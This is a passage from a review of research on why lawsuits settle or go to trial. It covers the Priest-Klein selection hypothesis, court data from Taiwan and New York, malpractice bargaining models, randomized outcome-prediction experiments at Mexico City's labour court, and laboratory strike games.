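A better test is whether plaintiffs' win rates get closer to 50 percent as trials get rarer. Waldfogel (1993), in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, tested this across case types and judges in the American federal courts. Plaintiffs won close to half of the trials in groups where only about a tenth of cases were tried, but where trials were common, they won nearly all of them in some groups and very few in others. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a win rate based on a handful of trials is more likely to be extreme.

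In a later study, Waldfogel compared cases that judges decided early in a lawsuit with those decided late, after more other cases had settled. Win rates were closer to 50 percent in the late group. He took this as evidence against models in which one side has private information, because they seem to predict that the better-informed side wins an ever larger share as settlement removes its weaker cases. Wei Cui and Zhiyuan Wang found a similar relation in suits against Chinese government agencies. Plaintiffs usually won less than half of the judgments, but they won more often where fewer cases reached judgment.

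Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller asked what pushes plaintiffs' win rates away from 50 percent. According to Klerman and Lee, they found that the win rate was 3.8 percent lower when the defendant had more at stake, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Most of the other factors they tested had significant explanatory power, including private information, disputes about the amount of damages rather than liability, high stakes, and conflicts of interest between lawyers and clients. Private information may therefore help determine who wins at trial, but the study did not measure how many trials it causes.

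### Half a million cases from Taiwan

Taiwan is a hard test of the model because most cases there end in a judgment. Chang and Hubbard studied 476,709 civil cases that ended between 2010 and 2015. Only 24 percent settled, even counting withdrawn cases as settlements. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 86 percent of judgments, far from an even split.

The two divided the cases into groups by region, procedure, level of court, type of dispute and year of filing. They asked whether win rates were closer to 50 percent in groups that settled more often. The table gives the estimated change in the win rate's distance from 50 percent when a group's settlement rate is 10 percentage points higher.

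| Cases included | Change in distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| All | −2.2 points |
| All except debt collection | −1.2 points |
| Claims above US$75,000 | +0.4 points, not significant |
| Claims above US$75,000, except debt collection | +0.4 points, not significant |

The relation is in the predicted direction but small, and it disappears among large claims. Default judgments, which are entered against defendants who do not contest the case, may also account for part of it. They end about 70 percent of suits over unpaid loans and about 17 percent of other suits. A defendant who never takes part can neither settle nor win, so groups of cases with many such defendants will have few settlements and a very high plaintiff win rate, even if nobody has chosen which cases to try. When Chang and Hubbard excluded debt cases, the estimate fell by almost half, but the remaining cases still included some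 defaults.

They also tested whether large claims are less likely to settle. When the stakes rise but trial costs don't, a smaller difference between the two forecasts is enough to cause a trial. Excluding debt cases, they found that doubling the amount claimed was associated with a settlement rate about 1 percentage point lower. This supports the formula for when parties go to trial, but models with private information generally predict the same thing.

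Win rates moved towards 50 percent as claims got larger, even though large claims settled less often. Chang and Hubbard suggest that this is because the size of a claim affects which suits are worth filing. If a suit costs 20, a claim for 40 is worth bringing only if the chance of winning is above 50 percent, while a claim for 200 needs only a chance above 10 percent. Small claims that are filed therefore tend to be strong. The same reasoning should apply to appeals, but win rates on appeal did not follow the pattern.

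Private information ought to matter more in Taiwan than in the United States, because Taiwanese courts have no broad discovery. Chang and Hubbard expected it to matter most in injury cases, where only the defendant knows how careful he was. When they excluded debt cases, win rates in injury suits were 3.6 percentage points farther from 50 percent than those in contract, trademark and labour suits. But the result reversed when they counted a partial win as half a win.

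They conclude that their evidence counts against models in which only one side has private information. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that cases range from certain losses to certain wins. In the earlier screening example, the plaintiff's chance of winning was never below 40 percent, so her win rate at trial could not fall below 40 percent, however rare trials became. A move towards the middle is therefore compatible with private information if very weak and very strong cases are uncommon. Gelbach objects more broadly that a sufficiently flexible version of Priest and Klein's model can reproduce almost any combination of settlement and win rates. Chang and Hubbard reply that researchers can still test the model if they fix their assumptions in advance, and that a model flexible enough to fit every result would be useless as a guide.

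### Why win rates do not measure uncertainty

None of these results shows that less uncertainty means fewer trials. Private information, differing forecasts or unequal stakes can each produce a selection effect. A win rate near 50 percent may mean that the parties forecast well, or only that the underlying disputes are evenly balanced.

The table illustrates this with the earlier example of the speeding driver. It gives approximate results for different average speeds, with a limit of 30 mph and the same spread of disputes and legal costs as before.

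| Average speed in disputes | Size of each side's errors | Disputes that go to trial | Trials won by plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 5 mph | 19% | 50% |
| 30 mph | 0.1 mph | 0.6% | 50% |
| 25 mph | 5 mph | 15% | 22% |
| 20 mph | 5 mph | 8% | 7% |

When the average speed is at the limit, plaintiffs win half of trials whether the parties forecast badly or almost perfectly. When the average falls from 25 to 20, the trial rate drops by nearly half, even though the parties know no more than before. A researcher who looked only at trial rates might attribute this drop to better forecasts when weaker cases caused it.

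Siegelman and Donohue (1995), in *The Selection of Employment Discrimination Disputes for Litigation*, reasoned that workers who lose their jobs in a recession have more reason to sue because they are less likely to find new work, so they file more weak cases. Discrimination cases filed in recessions were more likely to settle, and plaintiffs won fewer of those that went to judgment. Changes in the parties' relative stakes or in the types of case could not explain these results.

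The drop in the win rate also contradicts Priest and Klein's strongest claim, that selection is so complete that one can infer nothing about the underlying disputes from win rates. Klerman and Lee add that many studies find decisions vary with the judge's gender, race and appointing president, which should not show up in win rates if selection were complete. But the higher settlement rate in recessions came from a change in the mix of cases, so it is not evidence that better information prevents trials.

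Waldfogel found that plaintiffs win close to half of trials in the types of case where trials are rare. In Priest and Klein's model, accurate forecasts by the parties cause both the low trial rate and the win rate near half. But trials may also be rare because they would cost too much compared with the sum in dispute, and the parties' forecasts could then be poor.

### Estimates of the parties' uncertainty

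To test whether uncertainty raises the trial rate, researchers need a measure of uncertainty. Waldfogel estimated one by fitting Priest and Klein's model to each judge's trial rate and plaintiff win rate. For each of three types of case, he found the legal standard, the difference in stakes and the size of the parties' errors that best fit the data. He inferred that outcomes are less predictable in injury cases than in contract or property cases, and that defendants have more at stake than plaintiffs in injury cases but less in the other two.

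These estimates are plausible, and critics of American injury law have long complained that its standards are unclear. But the estimates are circular as a test of whether uncertainty causes trials, because the model assumes that trials result from errors in the parties' forecasts. Any type of case with more trials than its stakes and standard can explain is therefore estimated to have larger errors.

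Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, dealt with this problem by gathering separate evidence on the legal standard, the stakes and the parties' uncertainty in six types of case. They also estimated these by fitting the model to trial rates and win rates. The estimates matched the separate evidence for four of the six types. This is the most relevant result from the court records because the evidence on uncertainty did not come from the trial rates it was supposed to explain.

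The test is still small, because it covers only six types of case, and these differ in many ways besides predictability. Chang and Hubbard call the separate evidence proxies and the support for the model mixed. Siegelman and Waldfogel could account for the other two types by letting plaintiffs be more uncertain than defendants, but adding an adjustable quantity makes any model fit better. The change also brings the model closer to one with private information, in which the defendant knows more about the case than the plaintiff.

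In *Tort Liability and Settlement Failure*, Asmat and Tennyson (2016) tested Priest and Klein's model using changes in American law on insurers that treat claims in bad faith, for example by unreasonably refusing to settle. The law differed between states and changed from the 1970s to the 1990s, and they studied car insurance claims from those years. They report evidence consistent with the model's account of how variance in the parties' estimates matters. But an insurer that faces extra liability for refusing to settle also has more to lose, so such a law may affect settlements by changing the stakes as well as the estimates.

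### The New York closing statements

The strongest challenge to the selection effect comes from New York. Lawyers in Manhattan and the Bronx who work for a share of the winnings must file a "closing statement" with the court when an injury case ends, even if it never became a lawsuit. The statement records how much the client received, so that the court can check the lawyer's fee. Settlement amounts are usually secret, but these records let researchers compare them with court awards.

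For *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) obtained confidential access to 292,689 closing statements from 2004 to 2013. Clients had abandoned 13 percent of the cases. Of the rest, 98.5 percent settled and courts decided 3,849, of which plaintiffs won 29 percent.

| | Settled cases | Cases decided by a court |
|---|---|---|
| Average recovery | $89,168 | $92,534 |
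| Median recovery | $12,000 | $0 |
| Top tenth received at least | $125,000 | $78,845 |

Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared settlements with court awards. Only 29 percent of plaintiffs who went to court won, and the winners received $315,187 on average. Counting losses as zero, the average court award differed from the average settlement by less than 4 percent. They also compared the whole distributions, multiplying each award by the 29 percent chance of winning because a settlement reflects the risk of losing. The two distributions were remarkably similar. They suggest the simplest interpretation is that tried cases are close to a random sample.

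The match is less exact than it looks. Formal tests reject the hypothesis that the distributions are the same, and Helland and colleagues attribute this mainly to settlements clustering at round figures such as $25,000. Awards also vary so much that the average judgment has a margin of error of about $20,000 either way, so a difference of a fifth could have gone unnoticed. Multiplying every award by 29 percent also assumes that plaintiffs are as likely to win large cases as small ones, which nobody can check because the records don't show what the losing plaintiffs would have received.

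Even identical average settlements and judgments would not rule out selection, because a settlement depends on bargaining power as well as on the strength of the case. The more valuable cases might settle, but for less than they are worth because defendants are the tougher bargainers. The average settlement could then equal the average judgment by coincidence, a possibility that Helland and colleagues raise.

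The New York figures also fit the 50 percent prediction poorly. With 98.5 percent of cases settling, New York is about as close to Priest and Klein's limit as a real court system gets, yet plaintiffs won only 29 percent of the time. Unequal stakes could explain the low win rate, and so could high trial costs, since half of the settlements were for $12,000 or less and few people would take such a small claim to trial, even if the outcome were uncertain.

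Simple models with private information do worse. In the basic screening model, every plaintiff gets the same settlement offer, but real settlements ranged from $1 to more than $1 million. In Reinganum and Wilde's signalling model, the defendant refuses larger demands more often, and if damages ranged from a few cents to millions, he would refuse almost every demand. Helland and colleagues calculated that, with New York's judgments, fewer than 1 percent of cases would settle under this model, and the average settlement would be $2.

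They then showed that more flexible versions of all the standard models can match the data. In their general screening model, both sides know how much the plaintiff would receive if she won, but only one side knows how likely she is to win. When the defendant knows more, the weaker cases go to trial, and when the plaintiff knows more, the stronger ones do. The two effects cancel out if the two kinds of case are mixed in the right proportions. This is guaranteed to work for New York only if a trial costs each side at most about 14 percent of the judgment more than settling. Helland and colleagues consider this realistic because the parties have already spent much of the money by the time they settle.

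They also built a new model without any selection. Both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning, but they make separate errors in estimating the damages, and the errors are proportional to the true amount. Suppose the chance is 29 percent, a trial costs each side a tenth of the damages it expects, and the true damages are 100. A plaintiff who expects damages of 150 values a trial at 43.5 minus 15 in costs, so she will accept no less than 28.5. A defendant who expects damages of 70 thinks a trial would cost him 20.3 in damages plus 7 in costs, so he will pay at most 27.3, and the case goes to trial. If the true damages are 1,000 and the proportional errors are the same, every amount is ten times as large and the case still goes to trial. Large and small cases are therefore equally likely to be tried.

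Uncertainty still causes trials in this model. With the same chance of winning and the same costs, every case settles if neither side's estimate can be off by more than 34 percent. If errors can reach 41 percent in either direction, and all errors in that range are equally likely, 1.5 percent of cases go to trial, as in New York. If errors can reach 50 percent, the trial rate is about 5.5 percent. Better forecasts could therefore prevent trials even if the evidence counts against selection.

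Helland and colleagues prefer the model without selection because it needs the fewest assumptions. Klerman and Lee, who co-wrote the New York study, treat it as an exception in their 2025 review and note that nearly all the other evidence points to some selection. New York's records show how much money changed hands, whereas Studdert and Mello's experts judged whether the doctor had made a mistake. So the parties might settle large and small claims equally often and still settle well-founded claims more often than baseless ones.

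### Private information or optimism in malpractice suits

Some economists use structural estimation, in which they start from a full model of bargaining and use settlement records to estimate things nobody observes, such as what each side believed. If the model is right, they can use it to predict how many cases would go to trial under different rules.

Sieg (2000), in *Estimating a Bargaining Model with Asymmetric Information*, applied the method to medical malpractice disputes in Florida. In Sieg's model, one side makes a single demand, a jury decides the case if the other refuses, and only one side has private information. The fitted model reproduced most features of the data, and Sieg used it to simulate reforms such as limits on lawyers' fees and caps on jury awards.

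Merlo and Tang (2019), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, also studied malpractice suits in Florida. In their model, the patient and the doctor hold different beliefs about how the case would end, but neither has private information. Merlo and Tang inferred those beliefs from how often cases settled and for how much. According to Rice University's *Do unrealistic expectations lead to unsettled malpractice lawsuits?* (2019), they found that unrealistic expectations make settlement before trial less likely.

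Merlo and Tang also found that patients were more optimistic and doctors more pessimistic when the injury was more severe. Settlement depends on the two sides' combined optimism. Suppose a patient with a minor injury thinks she has a 50 percent chance of winning and her doctor thinks he has a 70 percent chance. Their estimates add up to 120 percent, 20 points too many. With a severe injury, the patient might say 65 percent and the doctor 45 percent, only 10 points too many. Merlo and Tang estimated that combined optimism shrinks as injuries become more severe, which would make the two sides' forecasts closest in the most severe cases.

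Neither study estimates what share of trials results from private information. Sieg's model includes only private information as a cause of settlement failures, and Merlo and Tang's includes only optimism, so each attributes the failures to the cause it assumes. Both models can describe malpractice bargaining in the same state, which suggests that researchers cannot identify the cause from settlement records alone. Even with a model that includes both causes, they would need further evidence to tell them apart, such as a record of what each side knew or expected before it made its offers.

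## What happens when litigants are given better information

Settlement records alone cannot show whether better information would have led more parties to settle. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff tested this on live cases at Mexico City's labour court in *Information and Bargaining through Agents* (2018 working paper, revised 2020). They gave randomly chosen litigants a prediction of how their own case would end, while the others proceeded as usual.

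### A slow court and confident litigants

Nearly all the court's cases come from workers who say an employer dismissed them without the legally required severance pay of at least 90 days' wages. The court received more than 35,000 new cases a year and finished fewer than 30,000. About 55 percent settled, compared with about 80 percent of similar disputes in Australia and the United States and 90 percent in Sweden. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from CSAE at the University of Oxford, Sadka explains that most of these cases involve small sums and simple law, so bargaining theory would predict early settlement.

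Workers who held out for a judgment usually did badly. They collected money in only 24 percent of the cases that judges decided, partly because many firms avoided paying by going bankrupt or moving their assets. Judgments took 2.4 years on average, even excluding the many unfinished cases. After lawyers' fees, workers lost money in about 40 percent of the cases that private lawyers filed.

The litigants expected much better. The table compares their own estimates of winning with the researchers' predictions.

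| Experiment | Workers' estimate of their chances | Firms' lawyers' estimate of their own chances | Predicted chance for the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79% | 68% | 41% |
| Second | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Third | 89% | Not asked | 24% |

In the first experiment, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 147 percent. Part of the excess may be because they meant different things by winning. A worker can win the judgment and collect nothing, so both sides could expect to win the same case without contradicting each other. But in the third experiment the question was about winning a payment, and 44 percent of workers were certain they would win one.

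Many workers also knew little about their own suits. Only 27 percent of those surveyed knew that the basic entitlement was 90 days' pay. When asked whether they had claimed particular items, such as overtime or getting their job back, between 20 and 50 percent gave the wrong answer.

### How the researchers predicted outcomes

Sadka and colleagues built what they called a calculator from the court's old files. For the first experiment they used 2,158 cases filed in 2011 and 2012 in one of the court's 20 subcourts. Judges had decided only 55 of these, so the researchers added 241 older cases that had ended in a judgment. For the later experiments they used 5,005 cases from five subcourts.

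The researchers took facts from each file that were available when the suit began, such as the worker's wage, hours, time in the job, industry and claims, and whether the lawyer was public or private. They fitted several statistical models, ranging from simple regressions to machine-learning methods, on 70 percent of the cases. For each outcome, they kept the model that best predicted the remaining 30 percent.

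A sample sheet from the first experiment shows what the parties received. The worker earned 350 pesos a day and was legally owed 44,110 pesos, about $2,200. The sheet gave these predictions:

| How the case ends | Probability | Worker receives (pesos) |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 65.1% | 26,052 |
| Worker drops the case | 25.6% | 0 |
| Case expires | 3.4% | 0 |
| Judgment with payment | 3.4% | 50,925 |
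| Judgment without payment | 2.5% | 0 |

The sheet printed the worker's expected compensation as 18,699 pesos, the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability. This is less than half the legal entitlement.

The calculator left out the slowest cases, because about 29 percent of the cases filed in 2011 and 2012 were still open when the researchers built it. This matters little for the predicted settlements, since most settlements happen within two years. The researchers also compared finished and unfinished cases and found that their observable characteristics were similar.

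Selection may be a bigger problem. The calculator estimated a worker's chances in court from cases that had reached judgment, and these may have been weaker than the cases that settled. If so, the calculator would understate how an ordinary worker would do in court, and some of the workers' apparent overconfidence would be an error in the calculator's estimates.

### The three experiments

| Experiment | Dates | Who took part | Total | Received a prediction |
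|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | March–May 2016 | Cases at any stage in one subcourt | 636 | 315 |
| Second | October 2016–February 2017 | Cases at their first hearing in five subcourts | 1,096 | 768 |
| Third | May 2017–August 2018 | Dismissed workers who had not yet filed a suit | 1,929 | 925 |

In the first two experiments, the control group had an ordinary hearing, apart from a short survey. In the other group, a research assistant gave everyone present a printed sheet and spent about five minutes explaining it. The assistant then asked whether they wanted to postpone the hearing for a few minutes and negotiate with the help of a conciliator, a court employee who helps parties settle. (In the second experiment the parties had to request any delay themselves.)

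The sheet also changed between the two experiments. In the first, both sides received the same one. In the second, each side saw the predicted settlement and a reason to fear a judgment. Workers saw how often people in their position collected nothing, and firms saw how much successful workers collected on average.

### Settlement rose when the worker was in the room

In the first experiment, 6 percent of control cases settled on the day of the hearing, compared with 11 percent of cases with a prediction. In the second, the rates were about 16 and 20 percent, a similar gain in percentage points but a much smaller proportional gain, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

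The increase came almost entirely from cases in which the worker attended the hearing. Lawyers nearly always came, but workers came only 18 percent of the time. The table shows how the prediction changed the settlement rate in the two experiments combined.

| | Worker present | Worker absent |
|---|---|---|
| Settled the same day | +15 points | +2 points |
| Settled within about 42 months | +9 points | −2 points |

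When the worker was present, 23 percent of control cases settled the same day, so the prediction raised the rate by about two-thirds. This is the only statistically significant figure in the table, and it is based on roughly 310 cases.

Seira says in the CSAE podcast that the effect lasted for four years, so the prediction must have produced settlements that would never otherwise have happened. The long-term estimates are compatible with this but too imprecise to establish it. They also imply almost no change in the average settlement rate across all cases after 42 months, because the estimate is small and negative for the large majority of cases, in which the worker was absent.

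The raw counts look more favourable. By 2020, 48 percent of the cases with a prediction had settled, compared with 41 percent of control cases, and fewer had ended in a judgment without payment. But some of the difference may reflect the mix of cases, because about 71 percent of the cases with a prediction came from the second experiment, compared with half of the control cases.

The prediction also shortened cases by almost four months on average when a worker with a private lawyer was present, though this result was of borderline significance. Cases that never settled were no faster than before, so the time saved came from the extra settlements.

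### What workers gained

More settlements would be bad for workers if they gave up good claims for small sums. Sadka and colleagues compared the amounts workers were awarded, after lawyers' fees. They discounted later payments by 50 percent a year, the rate implied by the median worker's survey answers.

Among workers who attended, the prediction raised the average award by about 100 pesos, or $5, far less than the margin of error. The spread of awards changed more, with fewer workers receiving nothing and fewer receiving very large awards. On a scale that gives large awards less weight, the gain from receiving the prediction in person was statistically significant.

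The typical worker therefore seems to have benefited, although the average award hardly changed. Workers also bore less risk. The comparison probably understates their gain, because it counts court awards in full even though workers often fail to collect them.

### Lawyers who may not pass the information on

Sadka and colleagues think the private lawyers did not tell absent clients about the prediction because the lawyers had reasons to keep the case going. Economists call the client the principal and the lawyer the agent.

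A private lawyer at the court typically charges about 2,000 pesos to file a case and takes 30 percent of what the worker collects. The filing fee lets the lawyer profit from even a hopeless case. Because of the 30 percent share, lawyer and client both gain from a larger payment, but they can still disagree about when to settle.

Suppose the firm offers 20,000 pesos today, and a judgment in three years has an even chance of bringing 80,000 or nothing. The judgment is worth 40,000 on average. A worker who discounts the future by 50 percent a year values that at about 11,900 today, so she should settle. A lawyer who discounts by 15 percent values it at about 26,300 and would rather wait. The lawyer also has dozens of other cases, so losing one matters much less to the lawyer than to the worker.

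Other findings fit this account. Clients of private lawyers knew less about their own claims than clients of public lawyers, who earn a fixed salary. In similar cases, private lawyers demanded 86 percent more than public lawyers but recovered no more, and their clients had to pay legal fees out of the proceeds.

Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2019), in *Information and Lawyer Quality*, found signs of worse behaviour among lawyers who got most of their clients from intermediaries on the courthouse steps. These lawyers filed 22 percent of the suits that workers knew about, but 70 percent of those that workers denied having filed. Based on conversations at the court, the researchers suspect that some of these lawyers trick workers into signing a power of attorney, file a suit, take a private payment from the employer and drop the case.

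### Other reasons why presence might matter

The researchers did not choose which workers attended, so those who came may have been readier to settle or more willing to listen to a prediction. Sadka and colleagues point out that, in the control group, cases were more likely to settle that day if the worker attended, but most of this difference disappeared over the following 42 months. Attendance therefore doesn't seem to identify cases that were going to settle anyway.

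The researchers also used the timing of hearings to correct for differences between workers who attended and workers who stayed away. The court assigns hearing times at random, and workers were more likely to attend at the beginning or end of the schedule. After the correction, the prediction raised settlement by 12 points more when the worker was present than when the worker was absent, compared with 13 points before. The correction assumes that the time of a hearing affects settlement only through attendance, which the researchers could not fully verify.

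Many lawyers have a power of attorney broad enough to drop the case, and some control cases settled without the worker, so a client's absence does not rule out settlement, though it may make it harder. If the client's absence that day had been the only obstacle, settlements should have caught up later, but they did not.

The lawyers may not have believed the prediction, which is a harder objection to the researchers' account. In the first experiment, workers' lawyers were as overconfident as the workers about both winning and the amount. A lawyer who sincerely expects to win might see no reason to pass on a discouraging sheet of averages. But the lawyers might have exaggerated to a stranger in a courthouse just before a negotiation, so the survey cannot show whether their confidence was sincere.

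Some lawyers may have forgotten the details or explained them badly. Sadka and colleagues consider this unlikely because the sheet was simple. But an assistant had spent five minutes explaining it to workers who attended, and a lawyer with more than 30 open cases might not spend that long explaining it weeks later.

The comparison between private and public lawyers doesn't settle the question either. With private lawyers, the prediction raised same-day settlement by 19 points more when the worker was present than when she was absent. With public lawyers, the study found no such difference, which fits the researchers' account. But only 132 cases had a public lawyer, too few to rule out a substantial effect.

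On all of these readings, giving information to a lawyer did not have the same effect as giving it to the client. The readings differ on why, and nobody observed what lawyers told their clients. Sending the prediction directly to a random selection of absent workers would test whether the lawyer was the obstacle. Asking lawyers for their own forecasts, with a reward for accuracy, would help show whether they disbelieved the prediction or withheld it from clients.

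### Reaching workers before they hire a lawyer

In the third experiment, the researchers bypassed lawyers and set up an information booth at the court entrance for dismissed workers who had not yet filed a suit. They estimate that about a third of the workers who came to the court chose to stop there. Those who stopped received basic information about severance pay. On some days, they also received a personal prediction that gave the usual range of settlements, the share of judgments that brought no payment, and the share of cases still undecided after three years.

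Another group received the prediction and a letter inviting the employer to meet the worker and a conciliator about a week later. If both worker and employer came, the employer also saw the prediction. The table shows how many workers told the researchers they had reached an agreement with the employer.

| | After two weeks | After two months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | 32% | 50% |
| Prediction, change from basic information | No effect | +5 points |
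| Prediction and letter, change from basic information | +8 points | +16 points |

In the working paper's analysis of the same experiment, the prediction alone raised settlement before a suit by 6.4 percentage points, from 39 percent. Both results come from telephone surveys. In court records, the prediction alone had no clear effect on how many workers sued, although the researchers could find only 63 percent of the suits that workers reported. Workers who also received the letter were less likely to sue according to both the surveys and the court records.

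The letter roughly tripled the effect, although it gave the worker no more information about the likely outcome. It gave her a date, a place and someone to help her negotiate. It may also have put pressure on the employer, and employers who came to the meeting received their own prediction. The experiment cannot separate these effects. Sadka and colleagues suggest that a prediction has a much smaller effect when workers have no clear next step.

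The prediction also influenced whom workers hired. The share who sued with a lawyer found through the courthouse intermediaries fell by 3.3 percentage points, or nearly half, while the share who sued with another private lawyer rose by 3.7 points. This suggests that information can help litigants avoid hiring unreliable lawyers. However, the researchers found no improvement in the estimated quality of the documents lawyers filed.

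Two months later, workers who had received the prediction were about 7 percentage points less likely than the control group to say that they lacked money for food or had stopped paying for basic services. By then they had spent about an hour more on their dispute than the control group's average of 17 hours.

### A hidden fact or an optimistic forecast

The journal version, *Information and bargaining through agents* (2024), presents the result as the first experimental evidence from live court cases that reducing information asymmetries reduces delay. This is true in the broad sense that workers knew less about the court than experienced lawyers did, but it is less clear that the experiment removed the kind of private information that causes trials in screening and signalling models.

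The calculator used only the worker's details and the records of old cases, so it could not reveal what an employer might privately know, such as that a manager was willing to testify for the worker or that the firm had no money left to pay a judgment. Two workers with the same details got the same prediction even if one employer had much better evidence.

The experiment is therefore better described as correcting divergent expectations than as revealing private information. Yet workers' expectations moved little. In the third experiment, their average estimate of their chance of winning fell by 6 percentage points, which closed only about a tenth of the gap between their estimates and the prediction. Even this may overstate the change, because the researchers asked again within minutes and some workers may have tried to please them.

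A small change in beliefs can still produce noticeably more settlements. In Priest and Klein's model, the parties go to trial if their forecasts differ by more than their savings from settling, as a fraction of the judgment. If that fraction varied evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, narrowing the gap between forecasts by 6 percentage points would settle another 6 percent of disputes, close to what the third experiment found. This is only an illustration, because the researchers did not measure how much the parties in each case would save by settling.

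Presentation slides by Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018) report that expectations predicted settlement in the third experiment. This also fits the optimism explanation, but people already inclined to settle may be more willing to lower their expectations.

Workers may also have learned from the sheets how long cases take, which the question about winning did not capture. A worker who still expects to win may settle once she learns that the money could be years away. Such a worker would have held out because she did not know how slow the court was, not because she was too optimistic about the judge or because her employer had private information.

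Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one group a neutral forecast and another group the employer's actual evidence. The forecast should produce more settlements if optimism causes most trials, and the evidence should work better if private information does. The Mexican experiments varied only the neutral forecast. In their summary on VoxDev, an economics website, the researchers describe the aim as both adding information and reducing overconfidence.

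### Was it the information or the chance to talk?

Everyone who received a prediction in the first two experiments also had an extra conversation with a research assistant, who mentioned the conciliators. To check whether this alone increased settlement, the researchers gave other litigants a leaflet explaining that conciliation was free, fast and confidential. The leaflet had no effect, so they concluded that the content of the prediction mattered.

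But the leaflet was a weaker prompt than the one that came with the prediction. In the first experiment, assistants asked the parties directly whether they wanted to postpone the hearing and negotiate, whereas with the leaflet, assistants showed parties where to find the conciliators only if they asked.

The first experiment also had a third group, which the 2020 working paper omits. The researchers asked these litigants to meet with a conciliator before their hearing but gave them no prediction. According to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, this raised same-day settlement by about 5 percentage points, the same as the prediction did. Again, the effect appeared only when the worker was present.

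Conciliators may have corrected the parties' expectations in conversation, in which case both treatments worked through information. But they may also have helped by giving the parties time to talk, or by proposing a figure that neither side wanted to suggest first. The two treatments' similar results make it harder to attribute the effect to the statistics alone. They also suggest that the worker's presence mattered partly because she could negotiate and agree in person.

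### Information that arrives through procedure

The parties also learn as a lawsuit goes on, even without an experiment. Among the Mexican control cases in which the worker missed the hearing, the settlement rate rose from about 11 percent that day to 44 percent over the next 42 months. Parties may have settled because they revised their forecasts after seeing the other side's evidence, or because they ran out of money or patience, and the settlement rate alone doesn't show which. Waldfogel found that American win rates are closer to 50 percent in cases decided later, which is also consistent with forecasts converging during a suit, but win rates don't measure the forecasts themselves.

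Unlike the Mexican calculator, American discovery could reveal facts about a particular case that one side wants to hide. But Sobel's model of discovery treats the plaintiff as a single decision-maker who learns the evidence directly. In practice, documents usually go to the lawyer. If lawyers filter what they pass on to their clients, more disclosure may lead to fewer settlements than the theory predicts.

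The Mexican results are a reason to take this possibility seriously, but they do not show how large the problem is elsewhere. Most of the workers were using the court for the first time, and many had found their lawyer on the street. A company with its own legal department is much better able to supervise the lawyers it hires.

Mexico changed its procedure in 2019. According to J-PAL, employers and workers must now meet a conciliator before a suit can begin, and the experiments' results led to the rule that workers attend in person. Sadka says on the CSAE podcast that other pressures also shaped the reform, especially the new trade agreement with the United States and Canada. The experiments support the attendance rule, but they did not test making the meeting compulsory for everyone.

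### Predictions outside the experiment

The Mexican calculator, which predicts case outcomes, had measured effects in real disputes, but a similar tool that a company sells to litigants may not have the same effects. In Mexico, a research team with no stake in the dispute provided the predictions free, explained them in person and, in the first two experiments, gave them to everyone at the hearing. A tool that only one side can see may make that side less optimistic and help the case settle, but it may also convince an overly pessimistic defendant to fight, as in the earlier example of a better lawyer.

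Accuracy on past cases is therefore not enough to show that a prediction tool prevents trials. A vendor would need to compare disputes in which the parties received predictions with similar disputes in which they did not, preferably assigning the predictions at random. The vendor should also record who saw each prediction, because the Mexican experiments show that one given to the lawyer may have no effect on the client.

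A prediction based on past judgments also reproduces their flaws. If workers lost because they could not prove cash wages, the calculator's predictions are built on the assumption that later workers will have the same difficulty. Sadka and colleagues defend this as an accurate picture of the court that workers faced. But a worker may accept less than their legal entitlement because earlier workers failed to collect theirs.

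Widespread use of the calculator could change the outcomes it predicts. If its predictions led weaker cases to settle, the cases that still went to trial would be stronger, and a calculator based on older trials would be too pessimistic about them. Faster settlement might also attract more suits, which Sadka and colleagues note could offset some of the reduction in the court's backlog. Courts would have to keep updating the calculator, but most Mexican labour courts had not yet digitised their files when the researchers wrote their VoxDev summary.

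## Laboratory bargaining with known and unknown stakes

Strike records and court files don't show what each side knew before it bargained, so researchers have to infer it. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how much money is at stake and whether to tell both bargainers, one of them or neither. In *Learning from Strike*, Tournadre and Villeval (2001) give this as a reason for studying strikes in the laboratory.

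In most of these experiments, two students have a limited time to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Economists often call such a failure a "strike", but most real strikes end in a contract, while the students lose the money for good.

### When theory predicts a strike

In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of players divide a pie whose size only one of them knew. The other knew the two possible sizes and how likely each was. The players could send each other messages and bargain as they liked. The theory allowed for strikes in some treatments and ruled them out in others.

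The dividing line depends on the two pie sizes and their odds. Suppose the pie is equally likely to be $10 or $4, and the players now fail to agree over some of the $4 pies. Cutting the strike rate for small pies by 10 percentage points would save an average of 40 cents per small pie. But an informed player with a $10 pie would have more reason to pretend it was small. To prevent this, the uninformed player would have to leave him another 60 cents of every large pie. Even if she got all 40 cents saved on each small pie, she would lose overall, so the two cannot reduce strikes without making someone worse off.

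If the small pie is $6, she instead gains 60 cents on small pies and gives up 40 cents on large ones, so both players can do better without strikes. In general, the theory allows strikes when the small pie is worth less than the large pie multiplied by the probability that the pie is large.

Forsythe and colleagues found this condition very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. Their players differed widely in generosity and attitude to risk, but the main conclusions still seemed to hold. Tournadre and Villeval read the same results less favourably, because some pairs failed to agree over large pies even when the condition ruled out strikes. They add that strikes were more frequent when the pie was small and the condition held. The theory therefore correctly predicted which games would have more strikes, but wrongly predicted that some would have none.

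One player had private information in both kinds of treatment, so comparing them shows when private information leads to strikes, but not how many strikes would disappear if both players knew the size of the pie.

### Ten seconds to divide a pie

Camerer and colleagues ran a similar game with 110 people at two Californian universities, each of whom played 120 rounds with changing, anonymous partners. The pie was a whole number of dollars from 1 to 6, each equally likely, and only one player knew which. The players could not exchange words. Instead, both moved markers along a scale for ten seconds to show how much the uninformed player should get, and they had a deal if the markers matched for a second and a half.

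Their proof, described earlier, implies that strikes should become rarer as the pie grows. (The article's abstract says at one point that they should become more common, but this is a slip, because the proof and the results both go the other way.)

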